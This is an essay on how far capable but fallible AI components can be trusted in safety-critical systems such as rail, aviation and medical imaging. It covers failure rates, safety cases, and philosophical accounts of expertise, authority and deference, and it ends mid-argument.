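# How much trust fallible but capable AI components warrant in safety-critical systems

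## Safety-critical systems and the jobs AI components do in them

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable harm. Standard examples are aircraft flight controls, railway signalling and nuclear shutdown systems. Engineers have long built such systems out of machinery and rule-based software, and left trained people to do the tasks nobody could write rules for, such as recognising a pedestrian in the rain or reading a scan. AI components now do some of those tasks. An AI component is a part of a larger system, and its behaviour comes from training on data instead of from written rules. One example is software trained on a large set of labelled pictures to pick out pedestrians in camera images.

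Like a skilled person, an AI component of this kind is usually right and sometimes wrong, and nobody can predict exactly when it will be wrong. This similarity suggests using expert substitution, the practice of analysing an AI component as if it had taken over a fallible human expert's job and judging it as one would judge the expert. How well this works depends on the job and on how rare failures have to be.

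### The vocabulary of failure

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm, such as two trains on the same stretch of track. A failure occurs when a system departs from the behaviour its designers specified or its users expected, such as when a brake does not engage. A fault is the cause of a failure, and may be a broken part or a design mistake, such as brake software that ignores one of the wheel sensors.

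The word "error" is less settled. Dependability engineers use it only for a wrong value inside the system, which is caused by a fault and can lead to a failure. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a safety consultancy's report for the UK nuclear regulator, applies it to any AI behaviour that departs from the design intent. It uses this broader sense because nobody designed the inside of a trained model piece by piece, so it is debatable whether the model can contain a "fault". The broader sense can also be applied to people.

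A demand is an occasion when a component must do its job. Each time a train approaches a red signal, for example, the driver faces a demand to stop. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a component fails on a single demand, and the human error probability is the equivalent for a person doing a defined task under stated conditions. For parts that work continuously, such as an autopilot holding altitude, engineers count failures per hour instead. Multiplying the probability of failure on demand by the number of demands per hour gives the failures per hour. A component that fails once in 10,000 demands will fail about once in 10,000 years if it faces one demand a year, but about every four days if it faces a hundred an hour.

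Failures are often easier to count than demands. British railways had good records of trains running past red signals, but only driver surveys to show how often drivers met one. *Improving the understanding of SPAD risks using red aspect approach data* (Zhao, Stow and Harrison, 2016) matched live feeds of train positions and signal states and classified 137 million approaches to 9,386 signals, about 13 million of them to a red. The proportion varied greatly. At one Scottish signal, local passenger trains rarely met a red, while nearly 80% of empty trains did. Two groups of drivers who ran past red signals equally often per mile could therefore differ widely in reliability.

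An operating domain is the set of conditions for which a component is approved, such as certain roads, weather or patients. A shuttle bus, for example, might be approved only for one campus in daylight. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, contrast the automated Docklands Light Railway in London, where barriers keep people off the tracks and signals control the traffic, with self-driving cars, whose surroundings are far less orderly. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the shuttle, the argument might be that its speed limit leaves room to stop for any pedestrian on the campus, with braking tests as evidence. Because this argument covers one use in one environment, it does not apply to the shuttle on a motorway.

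### From one in a thousand to one in a billion

How rare a failure must be depends on its effects. The best-known scale is in the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which gives guidance on certifying large airplanes.

| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) |
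| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the airplane | about 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) |

The last figure comes from a qualitative rule that a catastrophic failure condition should not be expected to occur in the whole operating life of all airplanes of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each. For the largest fleets this is more than a billion hours, so the rate has to be around 10⁻⁹ per hour. The arithmetic is loose, since at exactly that rate the largest fleets would have one or two such events on average. The International Federation of Airworthiness gets the same number by starting from fewer than one accident in ten million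 hours for all systems together, assuming about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and dividing the allowance equally among them.

The requirement applies to the failure condition rather than to any single part, so aircraft can use parts with much higher failure rates. But the FAA also requires, with narrow exceptions, that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable it is. If one wrong output from an AI component could by itself bring down an airplane, showing that such outputs are extremely rare would not be enough.

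For critical systems in general, Bloomfield and Rushby use rougher grades. Weak assurance corresponds to about 10⁻³, modest to 10⁻⁶ and strong to 10⁻⁹, with an exceptional grade of 10⁻¹² for risks to human existence. They call these allocations speculative because the right value depends on how many systems are in use and how much harm each can do. Testing and operating experience can support much of the argument at the lower grades, but testing alone would take far too long at the highest grades.

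### Where skilled people fall on the scale

Researchers have rarely measured how often experts fail in ordinary work, but they have done so for train drivers approaching red signals. Harrison, Stow and colleagues derived the rate from operating data in *At the limit?*. Hyatt and Mcculloch, in *Human Factors in Accident and Incident Investigation and Reporting*, report the result as about one signal passed at danger (a stop signal passed without authority) in every 43,000 approaches to a red signal, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. Hyatt and Mcculloch add that this is close to the limit of human performance, judging by the rail industry's own estimate of the error probability for the task.

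A driver is not always solely responsible when a train passes a red signal. After this happened at Purley in 1989, prosecutors blamed the driver. A court cleared him years later because of new evidence that trains had passed the same signal at red four times before.

Most expert tasks are less clear-cut than stopping at a red light, so analysts often estimate their error rates. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) describes and updates one common tool for this, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART). The analyst picks one of nine generic types of task, each with a nominal error probability, and then raises that probability for conditions that make mistakes more likely. The nominal value is 0.16, or about one in six, for a complex task that needs a high level of comprehension and skill. For a completely familiar,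 well-designed and highly practised routine, it is 0.0004, or one in 2,500. Time pressure can multiply the probability by about 11 and unfamiliarity by about 17, so severe time pressure would raise the routine task's error probability to about one in 230. Bell and Williams screened about 25,000 papers, found 180 with usable data, and judged 32 of the 38 original conditions still sound. They think the open questions are more about how large the effects are than whether they exist.

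In aviation, the FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. The analyst therefore treats a crew action as either successful or not, and may count it as successful if the crew will recognise the warning and the required action does not overload them.

In the railway and HEART figures, skilled people fail between about one time in six and one in 43,000, depending on the task. Even a driver who failed at one red signal in 43,000 and met only one an hour would have to be more than 20,000 times as reliable to reach a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

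Railways are safe because most errors do not become accidents. According to RSSB's *Signals Passed at Danger*, a summary by the British rail industry's safety body, trains passed 260 signals at danger in 2022. Only a few went far enough for an accident to be possible, and those had about a 1 in 80 chance of a collision. Even if every overrun had gone that far, the figures would imply less than one collision in 3.4 million approaches to a red signal. Driving shows the same pattern. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles in the United States, which at 30 miles an hour is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That rate is for the whole road system, including crash barriers, airbags and other drivers who brake in time, and drivers make mistakes far more often.

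### Why a learned component is harder to vouch for

Conventional software reaches the upper end of the scale through a development process that cannot be applied to people. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the traditional process in eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do in it, search for hazards, write safety requirements and check that these deal with every hazard. They then specify how the system is to work, verify that the specification and the finished software meet the safety requirements, and present the argument in a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby report no accident to a modern aircraft caused by a failure of the verification step, although the methods are mostly code review, static analysis (automated inspection of the code without running it) and testing. The failures occur in an earlier step,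 when engineers check the requirements against the hazards. In the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor.

Machine learning undermines specification and verification, and so takes away the part of the process that works best.

The first difficulty is specification. If a customer asks for a component that finds people in images, nobody can write down, for every possible arrangement of pixels, whether it contains a person. As Adelard points out, anyone who could do that could probably program the rule directly and would not need AI. The training data therefore serve as the specification, and any mismatch between what the designers meant and what the data contain can affect how the component behaves. A set of street pictures with hardly any wheelchair users in it, for example, in effect specifies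 a component for a world where they are almost absent. It can even be unclear whether an output counts as a failure, because the correct output was never written down.

Trained models are harder to verify than conventional code. An inspector can trace a requirement to the lines of code that carry it out, but a model consists of numerical weights, and no particular weight corresponds to a particular requirement. Reviewers are left with black-box testing, in which they supply inputs and check the outputs. Outputs can also change abruptly between similar inputs, so correct answers on two nearly identical images do not guarantee a correct answer on an image in between. Models are also hard to repair. Retraining a model to fix one error alters its behaviour on every input and may well introduce new errors, so the developers have to repeat all the tests.

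Most deployed models will repeat the same mistake given the same input, so their failures are systematic, like software bugs, rather than random, like the failure of a worn bearing. In practice nobody can describe the set of inputs that lead to failure, and Adelard considers it more practical to treat the failures as chance events. This lets engineers speak of an AI component's probability of failure on demand. However, that probability holds only for a particular mix of demands, so it changes if the same component starts receiving more night-time images.

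Adelard concludes that AI components cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software in any but the simplest applications, but it does not recommend a ban. UK nuclear operators have to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and a component that removes more risk than it adds could meet this requirement, provided the remaining risk is tolerable. Some researchers hope to restore verification through an approach called Guaranteed Safe AI, which uses a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier. Bloomfield and Rushby object that this addresses only three of their eight steps and leaves out hazard analysis.

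A human expert would fail the same review, because nobody can completely specify what makes a good radiologist or inspect a driver's brain the way they would inspect code. Licensing bodies still approve radiologists and drivers based on examinations, supervised practice and their track record. This makes expert substitution appealing. But people told to drive from York to London fill in details that nobody mentioned, and McDermid and colleagues regard the lack of that kind of understanding in machines as the most fundamental safety challenge of autonomy.

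### Four jobs

The harm a wrong output causes depends on how it is used. McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous system as a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Adelard ranks AI systems by how much they may do unaided, from supplying information, to giving advice, to limited control, to full autonomy. Combining the two schemes and adding the supervisor's role gives four jobs that a person or an AI component can do.

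*Perceiving* means turning raw signals into a description of the situation, as a ship's lookout or a pedestrian detector does. Errors at this stage are dangerous because every later stage may work correctly but rely on a false description.

*Advising* means proposing something that somebody else accepts or rejects. A consultant giving a second opinion advises, and so does software that highlights a possible intruder on a security feed. The person who decides is supposed to filter out bad advice. Adelard doubts that this will always happen, because the operator needs time, experience and knowledge to spot a mistake, and a company may have bought the software to speed up the work or employ less skilled staff. Omissions are harder to spot than false statements.

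*Deciding* means choosing an action that then takes effect, from a small change to one valve within preset limits to a long sequence of manoeuvres. A decision can be bad even when perception is perfect, as when a self-driving car detects an ambulance but does not give way. McDermid and colleagues therefore analyse decisions separately from perception.

*Checking others* means watching someone else's work and stepping in when it goes wrong. The safety driver in a self-driving test car does this, as does a guard, which is a separate mechanism that can block or override a component's output. A checker's miss usually does no harm unless the person or component being checked has also made a mistake. But Adelard warns that supervision works only if the supervisor notices the problem in time and can still bring the system to a safe state.

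Suppose a pedestrian detector misses one person in 10,000. If it advises a security officer, the officer may see the intruder anyway. If its output directly controls a self-driving car's steering and braking, the car may not stop. If it backs up an attentive human driver, it contributes to an accident only when the driver misses the same person at the same moment. The same failure rate might be acceptable in the first and third uses and indefensible in the second. Whether the detector is reliable enough therefore depends on its use, and how far a system may depend on it has to be judged from the job, the evidence about the detector and the consequences of failure.

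## Whether an AI component can be trusted as an expert

A technician who doubts an old pressure gauge may still act on its reading because the boiler has no other gauge. The technician relies on the gauge without trusting it. Relying on a component means acting on its output, whatever one's attitude to the component. Trust is reliance plus what Durán and Pozzi, in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, call the "extra factor". Some philosophers think this factor is the trusted party's goodwill, and others think it is the party's ability to take responsibility.

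Bloomfield and Rushby build on a widely cited account by Jacovi and colleagues, which starts from ordinary trust between people. One person trusts another when they believe the other will act in their best interests and they accept being vulnerable to the other's actions. A patient who lets a surgeon operate trusts the surgeon in this sense, because the patient will suffer if that belief is wrong. Accepted vulnerability also provides a practical test of trust. If a hospital has a radiologist recheck every scan that its image-reading software has cleared, it accepts little vulnerability to the software and so trusts it very little, even if the staff praise it.

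Contractual trust adds a belief that the other party will stick to a specific contract. Jacovi and colleagues require this contract to be explicit when people trust an AI system. The contract, which need not be a legal document, could state that the pedestrian detector on a campus shuttle misses at most one person in 10,000 on campus roads in daylight. A friend who agrees to feed a cat needs no explicit contract, since both people know what that involves.

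Trust is warranted when it matches what the evidence shows the component can do. If the makers tested a detector only in daylight, trusting it at night is unwarranted, even if it happens to work well in the dark. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which depends on the tool's accuracy, its robustness to small changes in the input and the breadth of the data behind it. Trust is a relation between people and the tool, so people can distrust an excellent tool or trust a poor one. Because people can always misjudge a tool, *Caveat usor* (2023) recommends some vigilance towards even the best-designed AI system.

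### The friend and the postal service

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that people tend to trust AI the way they trust a friend, but that the only appropriate kind of trust is the kind they give a well-run service. Some of the argument's premises are stronger than others.

Bloomfield and Rushby's argument starts from a distinction by the security writer Bruce Schneier. Someone who asks a friend to post a letter relies on knowing the friend's background, motives and beliefs, which Schneier calls interpersonal trust. Someone who hands the letter to the Postal Service knows none of the staff but knows that rules, managers and laws constrain them, which he calls social trust. These two kinds probably do not cover everything. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes "reflective" trust, in which people hand over a decision only after assessing how reliable the other party is at that particular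 task, and "paradigmatic" trust, in which they stop assessing because experience has confirmed the earlier assessment. A clinic that checked a blood analyser against a laboratory for a year and then stopped checking has paradigmatic trust, which resembles neither of Schneier's kinds. This objection only slightly weakens the argument, because reflective and paradigmatic trust both depend on evidence about performance, which is what Bloomfield and Rushby want people to ask for.

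The argument's next premise is that interpersonal trust works because people can predict their friends, largely because friends are human and often from the same social circle. But a handler who has worked with a dog for months can predict it well, although the two share no culture and few motives. Long observation can evidently replace likeness, so the strangeness of AI does not by itself determine whether it can be trusted. Trust in AI must then rest entirely on observation, and past behaviour is a poorer guide to a trained model than to a dog because the model's outputs can change abruptly.

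Bloomfield and Rushby claim that AI gives no grounds for interpersonal trust. In their view, most general-purpose machine learning works by statistical association and has no understanding of the world or of right and wrong. They acknowledge impressive demonstrations, including one in which a researcher told ChatGPT to imagine it was an assistance robot watching a woman leave a supermarket with heavy bags and reach for a small child's hand near a car park. ChatGPT explained why offering to carry the bags was better than taking the child's hand. But they also point to Google's Gemini image generator, whose protective mechanisms distorted its pictures, and to findings that fine-tuning a model for a special purpose can unintentionally weaken its safeguards.

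The claim about understanding is the most contestable part of Bloomfield and Rushby's argument. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026), a philosophy thesis, presumes that current AI has no mental states but notes that some philosophers credit language models with something close to them. The argument does not depend on settling this dispute. It requires only that nobody can predict when the safeguards a model acquired in training will work, which would be just as worrying in a model that understood everything.

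The premise also fits chatbots, which people can befriend, better than it fits the components in most safety-critical systems, such as pedestrian detectors. But an engineer could still make a milder form of the same mistake. After seeing a detector recognise people standing, walking and cycling, the engineer may assume that it will recognise someone lying in the road, because any person who could recognise the first three could recognise the fourth.

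Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that if interpersonal trust is ruled out, the only trust left is the social trust that a well-engineered technology earns. Some philosophers think even this is too generous. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, holds that people can trust only agents who can take responsibility for their choices. The Postal Service has managers who answer for lost letters, but a model contains no one who could answer for its errors. Scientists normally handle methods they do not understand by trusting a colleague who does, but no colleague fully understands what a deep neural network has learned in training. On this view, scientists cannot trust such a network and can only rely on it blindly.

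*Of Opaque Oracles* uses the example of AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It argues that biologists can reasonably use the predictions without anybody fully understanding them, provided that empirical tests have shown the network is reliable for the purpose at hand and trustworthy researchers ran those tests. This seems right for engineering too. On this view, engineers trust the people who did the testing and rely on the network, and a safety case can include both.

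Other philosophers would accept less than good engineering requires. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, discusses a dispute between Baron and Fan. Baron thinks a sound inductive basis (roughly, enough good evidence from past cases) can make trust in an unexplainable system appropriate, while Fan thinks opacity rules such trust out. Robertson finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows. Whether a safety engineer can agree depends on how rare failures must be, because past cases alone cannot show that a component meets the strictest targets.

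Finally, Bloomfield and Rushby put social trust in engineering terms by treating the rules behind it as a contract, a breach of the contract as a hazard, and vulnerability as the harm a breach would cause. Trustworthiness then becomes almost the same as dependability, with the contract as the requirements. This leaves out the way friends fill gaps in their instructions. A friend who notices that the letter has no stamp will probably buy one, while the Postal Service may send it back. A contract covers only what somebody thought to put in it, so a component can keep its contract and still contribute to an accident. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about complex systems in general, which often fail because of unexpected interactions between parts that all meet their requirements.

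They also want something outside the AI component to enforce the contract, preferably a guard that engineers have assured by conventional means. They concede that this is hard for general-purpose systems. A guard on a writing assistant cannot distinguish a non-native speaker polishing a letter from a student committing plagiarism. A contract for a narrow job is much easier to enforce, because engineers can specify in advance what the guard must check.

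The argument gives good reason not to assume that an AI component will behave like a helpful person, and the case for an explicit contract still holds despite the objections. But the argument does not show how much trust the contract justifies.

### Experts, authorities and tree rings

Trust in an expert falls somewhere between trust in a friend and trust in the post office. Most patients never meet the radiologist who reads their scan, and could not follow the reasoning if they did. Ross argues that patients trust doctors because institutions examine and license doctors and can revoke their licenses. If a similar arrangement could cover an AI component, much of its contract might already be written.

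Four cases help test the proposals. A pressure gauge turns pressure into the movement of a needle by a mechanism its maker understands completely. A trained sniffer dog finds explosives, but nobody can write down how it tells one smell from another. A radiologist recognises tumours, knows what a tumour is and can discuss a doubtful scan with a colleague. An image-reading model, trained on thousands of labelled examples, marks suspected tumours on the same scans.

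In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) deny that an AI model can be an expert. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the abilities of the person who has it. On this account, expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities, and high predictive accuracy cannot replace either. *New Publication*, a notice from the University of Zurich's biomedical ethics institute (IBME), summarises their view as allowing AI at most a weak authority in certain contexts. But they think a person who successfully makes an AI system part of their own work can form a "hybrid" agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. They want discussions of trust to be about this hybrid.

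Treating the human and the AI component together as a hybrid expert fits a radiologist who has used the model for years and knows which of its marks to ignore. It also fits a police dog, which officers send out with a handler and never alone. It helps less when the component acts by itself. A self-driving car's detector has no human partner in the half-second before the car brakes, so there is no hybrid to assess, and engineers still have to decide whether to let the detector control the brakes. The idea also carries a risk when there is a human partner, because a hospital could count a tired radiologist who accepts every mark as half of a hybrid expert, although nobody is exercising any expertise.

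*Trusting Experts?* (Di Nucci, 2025) ties expertise partly to a person's or system's role. On this view, an expert must be trustworthy but need not be trusted, and formal qualifications are only evidence of expertise. Opaque AI is a difficult case for the view. If its advice is consistently reliable, people ought to trust it without understanding it. But if nobody can explain why it gives that advice, opponents can easily contest it, and the AI may be useless as an expert in an area such as public policy. Di Nucci adds that systems for analysing biopsies are plausibly not experts, because they support decisions rather than make them.

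This last point implies that if a hospital lets its image-reading model send patients for surgery without a doctor's approval, the model might become a candidate for expertise even though its error rate hasn't changed. The damage an error can do has changed, and that has to be kept separate in a safety argument from how often errors happen.

Hauswald instead widens the concept of epistemic authority, meaning a source whose judgement gives others good reason to believe it. The usual concept requires testimony and superior knowledge, which AI systems probably cannot have. According to Bell, the new definition covers anything that provides indicators of truth strong enough that a person should adopt the belief they point to, which would include a sufficiently accurate image-reading model.

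Bell objects that, under this definition, a tree would also be an authority on its own age, because its rings indicate it. An accurate pressure gauge would be an authority on pressure for the same reason. Bell thinks this reduces authority to mere reliability. An engineer might welcome that, since engineers have to measure reliability. But the definition treats the gauge and the model alike, although the evidence for them is very different. The gauge's maker can work out from the spring and the dial how large the error will be at an untested pressure, while the model's developer has no way to do this for an untested kind of scan.

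According to *Expert Authority and Its Assessment*, expertise and epistemic authority do not always go together, and people can rely on experts without believing them on their authority. A hospital that checks an outside radiologist's reports against later biopsies relies on those checks and hardly at all on the radiologist's standing.

### When the comparison supports an inference

Bell proposes keeping the concepts unchanged. People can ask what they would conclude if the AI system were a human giving testimony, and then check whether that conclusion also holds for the system. This doesn't require believing that the system has intentions, just as testing a small wooden wing in a wind tunnel doesn't require believing that it can carry passengers.

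To say when a conclusion carries over, Bell uses an account of analogy that the philosopher Mary Hesse published in 1966. Applied to a human expert and an AI system, it has three conditions:

1. The expert has observable properties that resemble properties of the AI system.
2. In the expert, those properties cause the further property of interest.
3. Nobody knows of an essential difference between the expert and the AI system.

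If all three conditions hold, we can reasonably infer that the AI system also has the further property. Bell changes two of the conditions. The second now also allows properties that make something true without causing it, because deserving to be believed is not a physical effect. Under the third, a difference matters only if it would break the link between the observed properties and the further property. For example, the fact that radiologists have childhoods and models do not is irrelevant to whose readings are more accurate.

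The method works best for choosing between two sources. A patient deciding which of two radiologists to believe can look at their past accuracy, whether other radiologists agree with them, and any interest that might bias them. A hospital choosing between two models can do much the same. Bell points out that a track record is exactly the same in both cases, since it is a count of right and wrong answers.

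A radiologist who passes a licensing examination can usually cope with scans the examination left out, because passing it takes general knowledge of anatomy and disease. A model may pass the same examination by picking up regularities that hold only in the kinds of scans it includes, so the hospital should not infer from a pass that the model is ready for unfamiliar cases. Bell accepts a limit of this kind, calling questions about the role a system plays "easy" and questions about its internal make-up "hard". The comparison with human experts applies mainly to the easy questions. The question that matters most in a safety case, how the component will behave on untested demands, is often a hard one.

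Bell also suggests adjusting the imagined human to match the AI system. For software that speaks to patients in a flat voice, one can imagine a nurse without normal emotional responses. For the image-reading model, one could imagine a radiologist who never gets tired, never asks for another scan and cannot discuss a reading. This helps up to a point, but the comparison is useful because people have experience with human experts, so it becomes less useful as the imagined expert becomes less like a real one.

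The burden of proof is a larger difficulty for safety work. Bell recommends treating AI as a testifier by default, unless a relevant difference is obvious from the start, and Hesse's third condition likewise concerns only known differences. Ignorance of how a model works therefore makes the analogy easier to accept. In a safety case, that ignorance should count against the analogy, because whoever wants to use the component has to show that the likeness holds. The method is a good way to find questions and possible answers, but those answers need their own evidence before they go into a safety case.

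### Opaque in different ways

Ross uses the comparison to argue that people may sometimes use AI they cannot understand, even when a lot is at stake. People already rely on experts they cannot understand. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a layperson can reasonably believe an expert without having done the expert's inquiry or being able to do it or judge the evidence. Ross adapts these conditions so that opaque AI becomes a candidate for an important task if neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the same scale, no transparent model could practically do it, and nobody can explain the opaque model in the time available.

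Whether the image-reading model meets the conditions depends on where it is used. It fails in a city with plenty of radiologists, because people there already read scans on the scale required, but it may pass in a region with a million unread scans and three radiologists. Ross accepts that the conditions would exclude many opaque systems already in use. However, they only test whether a model's opacity is tolerable, so a useless model could satisfy all of them.

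Ross again relies on institutions to establish reliability. A certifying body would test the models, and several models with different designs and training data would have to agree. Ross admits that societies learned which certifying bodies to trust over a long history, which AI lacks. He tentatively suggests measuring a model's experience in epochs, or complete passes through the training data. This would not help much, because a model trained on the same 10,000 scans a hundred times has still been trained on only 10,000 scans, and the hospital learns nothing from the repetition about how the model handles new ones.

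Boisseau has opposed the analogy with experts more directly. *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026) disputes the idea that people may trust AI systems as blindly as human experts because both are to some degree opaque. In a talk at the Collège de France, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, Boisseau also criticised the habit of presenting such systems as able to "make decisions" or "issue diagnoses".

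There is a good reason to side with Boisseau about opacity. A radiologist's reasoning is opaque to the patient, but another radiologist can question it, and an examiner can find out whether a correct answer was a lucky guess. Patients who trust a radiologist without understanding her depend on colleagues who do. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a summary of work on medical AI, describes a black-box algorithm as one that no person or group of people can survey. Nobody can question the image-reading model's reasoning as a colleague would, so the hospital needs a different check, such as a much larger test.

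In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply that Boisseau has mistaken the purpose of the analogy, which is to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that AI is an expert. They reject Boisseau's objections and describe AI as a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

The clarification is fair, but it does not remove the difference in opacity. If the analogy is about trust, its defenders must say what makes trust in a radiologist reasonable and show that the model has the same quality or one equally good. The idea of a mixed category is more useful to engineers. The image-reading model is like an instrument in that the hospital owns it, can test it on thousands of scans overnight and can switch it off, but it is like an expert in that nobody can work out its errors from its design. A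 safety case can use the hospital's ability to test and control the model, but it has to compensate for the model's opacity.

### Reliability without understanding

Process reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs, so it avoids the question of what kind of thing the model is. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this theory to computer simulations, which are often too long for anyone to check step by step, and called the result computational reliabilism. They named four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: verification and validation, tests of whether its results survive small changes, its history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts in the field. Durán and Pozzi present computational reliabilism as a major competitor to transparency, the more popular idea that people have to see how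 an algorithm works before relying on it.

For the image-reading model, validation would mean comparing its marks with biopsy results. Robustness tests would show whether the marks stay in the same place when a technician changes the contrast slightly. The history would come from hospitals that already use the model, and radiologists could judge whether its marks make medical sense. Verification is weaker support here than it was for simulations, because the model has no specification to check the code against. For an airflow simulation, programmers can verify that the code correctly solves equations that physicists wrote down.

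A model's reliability also varies between groups of cases. Suppose 2% of a hospital's scans come from an old scanner and the model gets 20% of those wrong. These errors add only 0.4 percentage points to its overall error rate, which may still look excellent. But a low overall rate gives little reason to trust the model on scans from the old scanner.

Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, apply reliabilism to the safety claim itself. Their example is an AI system that predicts when an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator, where removing the breathing tube too early or too late can cause harm. A claim that the system is acceptably safe can be knowledge if it comes from a reliable process, such as reading and understanding the test results, though a justified claim may still turn out to be false. Kaas and Habli also distinguish how often the system wrongly declares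 patients ready, which is a matter of fact, from the highest acceptable rate, which is a value judgement. Somebody has to make that judgement before anyone can call the system safe.

How much trust a component warrants depends on how well its reliability has been assessed, as well as on how reliable it is. Careful testers can have excellent grounds for saying that a mediocre component fails once in fifty demands, and engineers can design around that figure. A vendor's claim that a component fails once in a million demands can rest on very poor grounds, even if it happens to be true.

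Applied to the four cases, the main positions come out as follows.

| Position | Pressure gauge | Sniffer dog | Radiologist | Image-reading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koskinen: only responsible agents can be trusted | Reliance only | Reliance only | Trust possible | Reliance only |
| Ferrario and colleagues: experts need understanding | Not an expert | Not an expert alone, perhaps with a handler | Expert | Not an expert alone, possibly with a radiologist |
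| Hauswald: authorities indicate the truth strongly enough | Authority if accurate | Authority if accurate | Authority if accurate | Authority if accurate |
| Bell: reason as if about a human testifier | Unnecessary, since the mechanism explains the errors | Useful for comparing records | Already a human testifier | Useful for comparing records, weak on untested cases |
| Boisseau: shared opacity does not justify equal trust | Its maker understands it | Opaque to everyone | Opaque to patients, open to colleagues | Opaque to everyone |
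| Computational reliabilism, extended beyond computers | Calibration | Trials with hidden samples | Examinations and audited readings | Tests on representative scans |

Airports let dogs search for explosives without deciding whether the dogs are experts. Nobody thinks that a dog knows what a bomb is, can explain its alerts or can take responsibility for a miss. Trainers hide samples, count hits and misses, and repeat the trials. They also have to make sure that the handler does not know where the samples are, since a dog can respond to its handler's expectations instead of the smell.

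### What a safety argument needs from an expert

A safety argument must specify the component's job and operating domain, because otherwise nobody can say what counts as a failure. It needs evidence of how often the component fails on the kinds of demands it will face in service. It also needs some assurance that the component has not changed since it was tested. Gauges drift, dogs fall ill, radiologists get tired, and a vendor can replace a model overnight with an update. Finally, the argument must establish whether the component tends to fail at the same time as the safeguards around it. If the radiologist and the model both miss faint tumours, having both read every scan adds less protection than their separate error rates suggest.

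An AI component's measured failure rate does not depend on whether it has beliefs, speaks sincerely, means well or is called an expert or authority. An assessment can therefore leave out these properties, although they are prominent in the philosophical debate. A person or organisation must be accountable for the system, but the component need not be. Explanations are valuable when they help someone catch a mistake, but an airport sniffer dog can't explain its alerts, so people check them by opening the suitcase.

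Understanding is harder to classify. A safety argument can be made without it, since neither the gauge nor the dog understands its job. But human experts' understanding leads them to make many safety checks that aren't in their job descriptions. A radiologist who receives the wrong patient's scan may notice that it shows a kidney the right patient had removed last year. The image-reading model will mark suspected tumours on whatever scan it gets. A hospital that replaces the radiologist with the model loses a check on patients' identities that it may never have known it had, and it has to discover that check before it can replace it.

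## How much weight to give a fallible expert's judgement

Suppose the hospital keeps both its radiologist and its image-reading model, and the radiologist disagrees with the model's reading of a scan. She has to decide how far to defer to the model, by adopting its judgement in place of her own or at least giving it special weight. Philosophers who study trust in human experts give two main answers to this kind of question: she should set her own view aside, or she should combine it with the model's.

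### Replacing one's own reasons

Philosophers call the first answer preemption. Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that "replaces my other reasons" instead of joining them (quoted in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of her 2012 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). She modelled this view on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority.

The main support for preemption is the track-record argument, which also goes back to Raz. Suppose the model is right on 95% of scans and the radiologist on 85%. She will be right 95% of the time if she always follows the model, but only 90% if she tosses a coin whenever they disagree. If she overrules the model less often than that, she will still be less accurate than if she always followed it, because the model is right in most disagreements.

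This assumes that she can't tell which disagreements she is likely to be right about. In the earlier example, the model misread 20% of the scans from an old scanner. If the radiologist misreads only 15% of them, she should trust her own judgement on those scans and follow the model on the rest. A defender of preemption can reply that the model was never an authority on scans from the old scanner. That is fair, but then somebody has to find out which scans the model is an authority on, and its overall record doesn't show this.

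Preemption also seems to require people to follow absurd advice. In a standard counterexample, a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. The usual reply is that the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority on this question, because it is far more likely that a good doctor has made a slip than that the dose is safe. This reply works only if the patient has kept some knowledge of his own about doses.

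Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) applies this debate to AI systems that outperform human experts. Preemption looks especially attractive for these systems because a narrow AI system doesn't get tired or have a career to protect. But Lange argues that three standard objections to preemption become stronger when the expert is an AI system.

One objection is that experts overlook things. A radiologist can ask a colleague whether he knew about the patient's lung surgery, but she can't ask the image-reading model, and its good record may lead her to assume that its reading already accounts for the surgery. Lange thinks this could leave her worse off than deferring to a human expert, whose fallibility is easier to see.

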